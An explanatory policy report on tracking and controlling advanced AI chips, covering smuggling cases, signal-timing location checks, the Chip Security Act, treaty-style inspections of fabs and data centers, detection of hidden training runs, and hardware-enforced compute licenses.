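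### Easier to count than uranium, harder to find

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because the balance equation for nuclear material works for them without measurement error. If a data center starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships 1,000, it should have 24,000. If an inspector finds 23,990, ten are missing, and the registry shows which ten. At a plutonium plant, an inaccurate scale might be the only cause of a small shortfall.

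There are also few enough AI chips to track. Companies make millions of high-performance chips a year, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, while ARCOS tracked billions of opioid pills a year.

A chip that has left the records is much harder to find than missing uranium or plutonium. Those materials give off radiation, and inspectors can swab a wall for traces years after the material has gone. A switched-off chip emits nothing, and in a crate it looks like ordinary electronics. A large cluster's power use could reveal it once it is running, but a smuggler could spread the chips across several ordinary data centers.

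Chips are also harder to track because they are reused. A patient takes a pill once, so the DEA loses little by ending its tracking at the pharmacy, though it misses what happens to pills after they are dispensed. A registry would have to follow a chip through years of training runs and possibly several owners.

The biggest difference is that chips, unlike plutonium, can be used remotely from another country. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia, and the registry would still show every chip in its proper place. This is why the November 2026 rule requires the identities of the data center's customers.

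### What would a significant quantity of chips be?

The IAEA designs its inspections around the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb. An equivalent for chips could be the number needed to complete a large training run in a reasonable time, for example 10²⁶ FLOPs (the threshold in Biden's executive order) in 90 days.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization, one chip therefore performs:

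10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 32,000 chips. They would fill 4,000 eight-chip servers, which would draw about 41 megawatts, not counting cooling. The chips' combined TPP would be roughly 43 times the threshold in the November rule.

This quantity is less firm than the IAEA's because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. 16,000 H100s could finish the same run in 180 days, and 8,000 in about a year, whereas half the plutonium for a bomb can't make the same bomb however long the work takes. Faster chips would also reduce the number needed, so a regulator would do better to define the quantity in TPP and add a time limit.

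The figure also depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. Nothing becomes dangerous specifically at 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a thief who steals a finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run it. A significant quantity of 32,000 chips is far too high to address that risk.

Even for training, the registry would have to be very accurate. If it covered 3 million chips and owners couldn't account for 1 percent of them, 30,000 would be missing, almost enough for the 90-day run. They would matter much less if they were scattered among hundreds of owners than if they were all in one place, but the total wouldn't show which was the case.

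### The evidence on smuggling

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says it is "indisputable" that chips reach China and other prohibited countries, but that nobody knows how many.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* collects some press reports. The New York Times reported that a market trader in Shenzhen was organizing a delivery of more than $100 million worth of chips. Bloomberg described a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If the chips sent to Russia were roughly as powerful as H100s, they were a quarter of the quantity calculated above.

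The Tom's Hardware article *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* cites other reports that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled to China in three months. At the price in the Russian deal, about $37,500 each, that would be around 27,000 chips. This is a rough guess, because smugglers' prices vary and some of the money may have paid for the rest of the server.

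In March 2026, US prosecutors brought an indictment over an alleged smuggling scheme worth $2.5 billion.

The accusations against Megaspeed, which rents computing power to Chinese customers, are also still unproven. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and Singapore police checked the company's sites, and the Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. Singapore has looked into whether somebody falsely declared that servers were going to Malaysia. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and has promised to cooperate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

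Nvidia has long played down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By October 2026 the company was calling the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That might be true, but the smuggled chips could still be enough for a large training run.

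### Timing a signal

A registry records where the owner says a chip is, and location verification checks that claim by technical means. GPS is a poor choice because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most proposals measure the delay of a signal instead.

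A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message spent at most 5 going each way:

5 ms × 300 km per ms = 1,500 km

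The chip must therefore be within 1,500 kilometers. Light travels through optical fiber at only about 200 kilometers a millisecond, so the limit is 1,000 kilometers if the signal went by fiber all the way.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't there. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows very little, because the chip could be in China or nearby on a busy network. The researcher Grunewald told Transformer that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" but can't tell exactly where it is.

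The method needs landmarks close to the chips, especially near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark in less than a millisecond. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. To cheat, the operator would need to extract the secret key and put it in another machine near the landmark.

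*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET more recently judged the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET also wants physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and an inspection in a country such as Malaysia costs much more than a software update.

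CSET compared pings with other ways of locating a chip, including physical, video and mail-in inspections and inventory software. It judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings combined with physical inspections did best. As the number of chips grows, pings are also cheaper than sending inspectors everywhere. But CSET warns that location verification has serious shortcomings that get too little attention.

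A chip that doesn't answer a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or in a secure data center with no internet connection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighboring machines regularly check that they are still together. To avoid detection, a smuggler would have to move the whole group, which would be harder for someone stealing a few servers than for an owner involved in the smuggling.

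Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that location tracking would create security weaknesses and burden trusted American companies, and that better vetting of customers and resellers would achieve more. Foreign buyers may also dislike tracking. In 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Hoefer is right that vetting matters, but it relies on the seller's diligence before the sale, and a later location check can catch a customer who seemed honest at the time.

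### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported chips. Congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill by December 4, 2026, but *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the three bills attached to it had changed little. The best guide to the Act is therefore the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by the blogger Rehman (2026), quotes that version's main provisions.

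The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country. The mechanism could be a ping, or a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. The bill also allows sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae. The department would have to require only one mechanism, and could choose which. Within the same year, it would also have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still somewhere it is allowed to be, or when there are signs of tampering.

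Stronger mechanisms would take longer. The department would have two years to study them and, if it chose to require them, up to two more to do so. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The original bill of May 2025 gave 180 days for the first mechanism and the reporting rule, and one year for the study.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment elsewhere before the auditors come. With enough warning, it might even borrow chips to replace ones it had sold. Serial numbers would expose borrowed chips, but only if the auditors know which ones to expect. The committee's text allows but doesn't require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. Without that record, an official who receives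 a ping from a chip in Thailand might not know that it should be in Malaysia.

The act also covers only chips sent to other countries or transferred within them, so a company that buys chips in Texas and hides them there would not have to report them.

### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, and he has an interest in showing that his bill would work.

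Nvidia's own decisions soon supported him. On November 30, three days before Huang testified at a public Senate hearing, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about three times the number in the 90-day calculation, but a small fraction of the millions that companies make each year.

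TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how the tool works. The data center operator installs a program that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can then use the results to show BIS auditors which chips it has and where they are. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the tool also checks cryptographically that each chip is genuine. It supports the older Hopper generation, including the H100 and H200, but without this check, so a dishonest operator could probably fake reports from those chips more easily.

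Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed when the requirement begins or how it will verify location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who refuse. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to them. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly install the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

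The association's claim now looks weak for ordinary reporting. But nobody has shown that the system can resist a smuggler with money and engineers, so "untested" is still fair in that respect. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that could be ready in about a year, just in time for the act's first deadline.

### Who would read the records?

The DEA had good data on opioid sales but did little with it for years. BIS, by contrast, currently has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers. A registry with pings would change that quickly, but BIS would then need staff to handle the alerts.

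If 3 million chips abroad were each pinged once a month and 99.9 percent responded correctly, BIS would still get 3,000 failures a month, mostly from faults and repairs. Staff could sort these by data center. A single failure among 10,000 chips is probably a broken chip, but staff should visit a site where 800 stop responding on the same day. Equally simple sorting of the opioid data would have picked out Mingo County.

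CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it isn't there, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or an independent organization. This would avoid the DEA's situation, where each distributor saw only its own sales. CSET prefers that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers that send the pings and collect the replies, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest. Under Nvidia's current arrangement, the data goes first to Nvidia, which loses a customer if it finds something wrong. Masters Pharmaceutical had the same conflict with the pharmacies it supplied.

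A registry might have shown officials how many of Megaspeed's chips were missing, but someone would still have had to decide whether acting on that information was worth a quarrel with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, although its investigation dated from 2024. According to The Korea Times, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump also said he understood both sides.

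## Can chip factories and data centers be inspected like drug and chemical plants?

A chip registry needs inspectors to check its entries, because most of them come from the companies that own the chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, is a useful precedent. Its inspectors visit ordinary factories that make products such as pesticides, plastics and dyes, much as a chip inspector would visit fabs that also make phone processors.

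### How the chemical treaty works

The convention bans chemical weapons but leaves many of their ingredients legal, because industry needs them. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and some of the chemicals closest to them. Laboratories can make these in small amounts for medical research or to test protective gear, and no country may hold more than one tonne in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use in bulk to make plastics. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since a government could convert their equipment to make weapons.

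Companies declare their production to their own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Plants above a higher threshold can expect inspectors. The table combines thresholds from India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, with notice periods from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716*:

| Type of plant | Yearly amount above which the OPCW can inspect | Notice before a routine visit | Maximum length |
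|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared site | 24 hours | Set in an agreement for each site |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

During a routine visit, inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, sometimes by taking samples. Singapore Customs describes these visits as cooperative rather than investigative. Singapore also licenses its chemical companies, and its own officials visit them separately to check that they meet the license conditions, according to a newer Singapore Customs page.

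OPCW inspections are rare. In the early 2010s the OPCW could inspect nearly 5,000 sites, about 85 percent of them in the "other" category, and it planned to reach 241 industrial inspections a year by 2014. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once in 20 years. For 2024 and 2025 the OPCW planned 200 inspections a year, 130 of them at "other" plants. If the number of sites has stayed about the same, the average plant in that category would be inspected every 33 years, while the FDA inspects the average drug factory every four and a half years. The OPCW visits the riskier Schedule 2 plants more often.

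Companies can protect trade secrets through "managed access", which the host government negotiates with the inspectors. Staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. If inspectors can't see something, the host must make a reasonable effort to show in another way that it is harmless.

Routine visits go only to declared sites, so they can miss undeclared ones, as the IAEA's inspections did in Iraq. To address this, the treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member country, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The host can't refuse, although the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote.

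As far as is publicly known, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though OPCW investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining it. If inspectors find nothing, the government that requested the inspection looks foolish and may have revealed what its intelligence services believed. Al Ramiah and colleagues want challenge inspections for data centers suspected of exceeding a compute limit. The convention's record suggests that governments might be equally reluctant to request them.

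### Licensing chip production

Al Ramiah and colleagues would support their DEA-style quotas by requiring a license to make high-performance chips above a set volume. Chip-producing countries would agree on a total quota and divide it among their manufacturers, somewhat as OPEC coordinates oil production among exporting countries. The quotas would depend on risk assessments, demand, stockpiles and geopolitics, which are much more open to dispute than medical need. A company that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could be fined, lose its license or lose access to lithography machines and design software.

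Each fab would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which inspectors would audit under rules modeled on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for drugs. GMP's rules on records would carry over well because fabs already track each batch through hundreds of steps, much as drug plants keep batch records. Auditors would want to check whether employees could alter or destroy those records, as employees did at the drug maker Intas.

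An inspector at a chip factory would need to know how many chips it made and where they went, which is closer to nuclear accounting than to a drug plant inspection. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules exist largely because a patient can't tell whether a drug is sterile or strong enough. The buyer of an AI chip can test it and will complain if it doesn't work, so a government inspector would have little reason to check quality.

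Counting finished chips is easy, but it is harder to establish how many the fab should have produced. A standard wafer, 300 millimeters across, has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, and some of them will be defective. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers:

10,000 × 60 = 600,000 chips

If a fab makes 600,000 chips and 60 percent of them work, it has 360,000 good chips. By reporting that only 55 percent work, it could record 330,000 and secretly sell the other 30,000, nearly enough for the 90-day training run. An inspector who only counted wafers would not notice, because the share of working chips varies and fabs keep it secret.

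To close this gap, inspectors would need each chip's electrical test results and would have to watch the fab destroy its rejects. They could also compare a packaging firm's memory purchases with the number of chips it reports. An H100 needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. A firm that bought enough memory for 360,000 chips but reported only 330,000 would have to explain the difference.

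Few fabs can make advanced AI chips, so an agency could afford to keep inspectors at each one permanently, as the NRC does at American nuclear power plants. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Because no government could tolerate shutting TSMC down, fines and a smaller quota for the following year would be more realistic penalties than revoking its license. A smaller quota would also hurt TSMC's customers, however.

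An international inspectorate would face a further problem in Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations or a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites there under an arrangement that involves the United States, so a workaround is possible. But China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for the island's most valuable factories.

### Inside a data center

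At a data center, an inspector could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the registry. The inspector could also roughly estimate how many chips the site can run from its power supply, and check the cables to see which chips can work together on a single training run.

The operator's records would give inspectors more information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud companies already collect for billing and maintenance, including the type of chips each customer uses, the hours, the network layout, the power draw and the data traffic. Each company's records cover only its own business, so they can miss a developer that splits its work among several cloud companies. A developer with its own data center may have no outside supplier keeping records.

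Inspectors can't tell from the hardware alone what a data center's chips have been computing, because the same H100s can be used to train a frontier model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Chemical inspectors have a similar problem, since one reactor vessel can make a pesticide or an ingredient for a weapon, but they can test the vessel for residues. A computation leaves only the files and logs that the operator keeps, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips while they run or rely on logs that the operator could have edited.

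Belfield describes one way to check chips remotely. An auditor sends a small cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work's content, which protects the operator's secrets. But the test can't show whether a busy chip's work is permitted.

### Recognizing a training run

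During training, the chips calculate at full power, pause briefly to exchange results, and repeat this cycle for weeks. Software called a workload classifier can learn to recognize such patterns.

Ansari reports that earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. They learned from data such as the logs of a computing cluster at MIT. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), those logs were released to help computing centers use their machines more efficiently, so the cluster's users had no reason to disguise their work. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against people trying to fool them.

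Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They built a classifier that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognize them. Its overall accuracy was 98.2 percent, but it was between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises, which it had not been trained on. They designed those disguises by studying an earlier version of the classifier, so a regulator would have to keep its own version secret.

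These results also assume that the readings are genuine. An operator that controls the machines could send the inspector false readings, or old ones recorded while the chips were doing permitted work.

Inspectors could avoid this by bringing their own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They could distinguish training from other AI work and from non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, using only the current. But a large data center has tens of thousands of chips, and someone would have to install and guard the probes.

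A single power meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for the repeating pattern that training produces in a facility's total power use. In simulation, the method found nearly all undisguised training runs, and the only disguise that regularly evaded detection for short periods made training much more expensive. Other equipment with a similar power cycle would also trigger a detection, and no one has yet tried the method on a real data center.

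Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs in a month and 50 are undeclared training runs. A classifier that catches 98 percent of them finds 49. If it also wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 9,950 jobs, it adds about 300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is real. The problem is smaller for the runs that matter most, because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and inspectors can check it many times.

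Even when the classifiers indicate that chips are training a model, an inspector would still need to know the total size of the run, because most training is legal under every proposal. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a common method of further training, a model spends much of the time generating answers for the developer to score, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

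### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on Sastry's paper, proposes that an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA eventually inspect data centers. The agency would set safety standards for frontier models, check that members follow them and help members share the benefits of AI. It would begin with standards that governments' AI safety institutes develop together. Inspections would come last, since the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model for them. The inspections would cover only the largest clusters, and inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

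A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join. Its members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, just as NPT members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. A country that stayed outside would keep the chips it already had, but Belfield argues that chips go out of date so quickly that a developer needs a constant supply to compete. The agreement would start with a chip registry, and he thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough for it.

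Critics of the IAEA comparison object that AI is software, which inspectors can't lock up or weigh. Belfield replies that training a model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, even though the finished model may be intangible. This reply works well for frontier training runs but poorly for copies of a finished model. Critics also doubt that governments agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield expects tests of new models to settle how dangerous they are, but governments can draw different conclusions from the same tests.

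Like the NPT, the chip agreement would divide the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that may not. Belfield concedes this and thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He points out that US export controls already exclude some countries, and that his agreement would offer them a way to regain access.

His plan has a larger gap, because he thinks the agency would probably have to start without China. The Soviet Union helped write the NPT, and each superpower gained some assurance about the other's allies. An agency of American allies could harmonize their rules, but it couldn't tell them what is happening in Chinese data centers. China also has its own chip industry, so the threat of withholding chips would weaken as that industry improves.

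### A treaty against large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has drafted a much stricter treaty that depends on China's participation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward such AI, possibly for decades.

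The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs, one hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, so a developer could not legally train a new model with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute.

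Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent utilization, 16 of these chips perform:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second

A small group of unmonitored chips would take about five years to reach the banned threshold. But it would pass 10²² FLOPs in 18 days, so it could carry out a run that legally needs approval without any inspector noticing.

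The limit on chips would also be hard to police. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect or a power company to notice. Universities and small companies own larger groups of chips and would have to move them to monitored sites. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, power data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could take over some of the monitoring.

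### Sovereignty and secrecy

Governments have often resisted letting foreign inspectors in. Belfield recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War until both sides agreed to rely on satellites and other methods that needed no permission. In the United States, the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

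Belfield proposes starting small and making inspections a condition of buying chips. This could work on countries that import them, but nobody can use it to pressure the United States, which controls much of the supply. Scher and colleagues rely instead on mutual fear. They would put the United States and China in charge of the agreement and support each country's own efforts to verify the other's compliance. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist today.

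Secrecy may be a harder problem. Belfield writes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The chemical industry accepted inspections and helped design the rules for them, but data center operators have more to lose than chemical companies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A spy among the inspectors could steal a model that cost billions of dollars to develop.

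Managed access could reduce that risk. Inspectors could count chips and check cables under escort without connecting any device to the network, and Belfield's random checks of a few racks would limit what they see. Measuring power could leak information even when done from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used similar physical signals to reconstruct parts of a model, and even users' text. A slow meter for the whole building would probably reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip.

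Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information but argue that continuing the race toward superintelligence would be worse. Their argument will persuade only governments that share their estimate of the danger.

The NPT lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep their military sites closed to the IAEA, and the United States and China would probably want the same exemption for military data centers. That exemption would be a problem for any of these plans, because a government could train a forbidden model in a military data center, where inspectors would have no right to look.

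## Can a license be enforced by the chip itself?

Inspectors can't watch every data center, and some governments won't let them in. An AI chip could do part of the inspectors' work if it stopped computing whenever it had no valid license. Drug and nuclear regulators have no experience with this kind of enforcement, because drugs and uranium can't be made to stop working when a license is missing.

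The closest examples are commercial. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel, which sells processors with some functions locked until the customer buys a license. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. It soon mistakenly released a test driver without the limit, and mining software later defeated the limit on other cards.

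### One license, from request to expiry

The design that O'Gara and colleagues describe is called offline licensing. An authority issues a small file that permits a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. (This file is separate from an export license, which is a legal permission that the chip never reads.)

The authority signs each file with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one.

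Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 1,000 H100s, and the authority allows each chip 10²¹ FLOPs. The operator sends the authority the chips' ID numbers, by email if necessary. The authority checks who the operator is and returns 1,000 files, each containing one chip's ID, a license number and the allowance.

A chip accepts a file only if the signature is genuine, the ID is its own and the license number is higher than the last one it used. Without the ID, the operator could use one license on all 1,000 chips. Without the number, it could load the same license again every month. The chip then records the license as used and starts counting. At 40 percent utilization, the allowance lasts:

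10²¹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

After that, the chip needs the next license. Ansari describes a version from the think tank RAND in which an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1 percent of its normal performance, so a month's work would take about eight years.

The method works in a data center with no internet connection, because the operator can carry the files in on a drive. A location check by signal would fail there. Someone who stole the chips would get at most a month of computing from them.

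The authority stops a developer by issuing no more licenses. Al Ramiah and colleagues value this because it would let governments halt large training runs even after the chips are installed. Each chip could still run until it used up its current allowance and any licenses the owner had saved. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that the authority demand proof that an owner has used its old licenses before it issues new ones. Smaller allowances would also make a halt faster, but a delay of a few days at the authority could then stop a law-abiding company's work.

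An allowance for each chip does not limit the size of a training run. With an allowance of 10²¹ FLOPs each, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ in total, which is the threshold in Biden's executive order. A large developer could therefore complete a run of that size on one month's licenses. To limit runs, the authority would have to add up each operator's licenses and ask what they were for.

The meter could count something other than FLOPs. O'Gara and colleagues list several options, including the data traffic between chips, which is heavy when many chips train one model. A chip could slow down that traffic without affecting its other functions. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the ticks of a chip's internal clock. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ of them, which would last nearly eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion a second. All AI chips can count cycles, and comparing several clocks on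 the same chip could reveal tampering. But cycles measure time more than work, so a chip that spends half its time waiting for data uses up its license as fast as a busy one.

### Where to put the meter

Ansari compares three designs. The first comes from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), in which Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block checks for a valid license and stops an essential part of the chip if it finds none, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would add very little to an H100's 80 billion transistors:

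10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have learned that protecting a small circuit against physical attack takes extra space and power. The blocks are also spread across the chip, with no sealed boundary to protect them.

The second design puts enforcement in a separate "guarantee processor," which sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data passing to and from it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor can erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip down.

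O'Gara and colleagues add that AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving a way in. False alarms could also be expensive. If each enclosure wrongly detected a break-in once every ten years, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have five or six false alarms a day, and each could destroy a chip.

The cheapest option is to adapt counters that chips already have. The H100 tracks its FLOPs, memory use, data traffic and power draw. But Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined cheat. He would use the counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and the sealed processor for international agreements.

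### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing compute on a four-point scale. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to one. These are some of his ratings:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' own records | Currently deployable |
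| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location verification by software | Near-term |
| On-chip metering of FLOPs | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on his judgment of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. When he wrote in April 2026, nobody had manufactured either the security blocks or the guarantee processor.

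Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms that enforce a license on the chip itself, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies started in January 2027, enough chips would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. In his pessimistic scenario, the United States and its allies lose their hold over advanced chipmaking by about 2032, and with it their power to require the mechanism in most new chips.

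Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip, but a firmware update could bring a weaker form of licensing to chips already sold. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a first version would take three months to develop and a more robust one six months, and that deployment was possible within a year. The H100 appears to have the main features the update would need, because it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and can block a return to older versions. It was unclear whether the chip had enough secure memory to record used licenses, though Petrie guessed that there might be room for tens or hundreds. Over five years, monthly licenses would need 60 entries and weekly ones about 260.

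The owner would still have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. Those incentives might persuade a cloud company that wants more chips, but they won't influence someone using smuggled chips in China.

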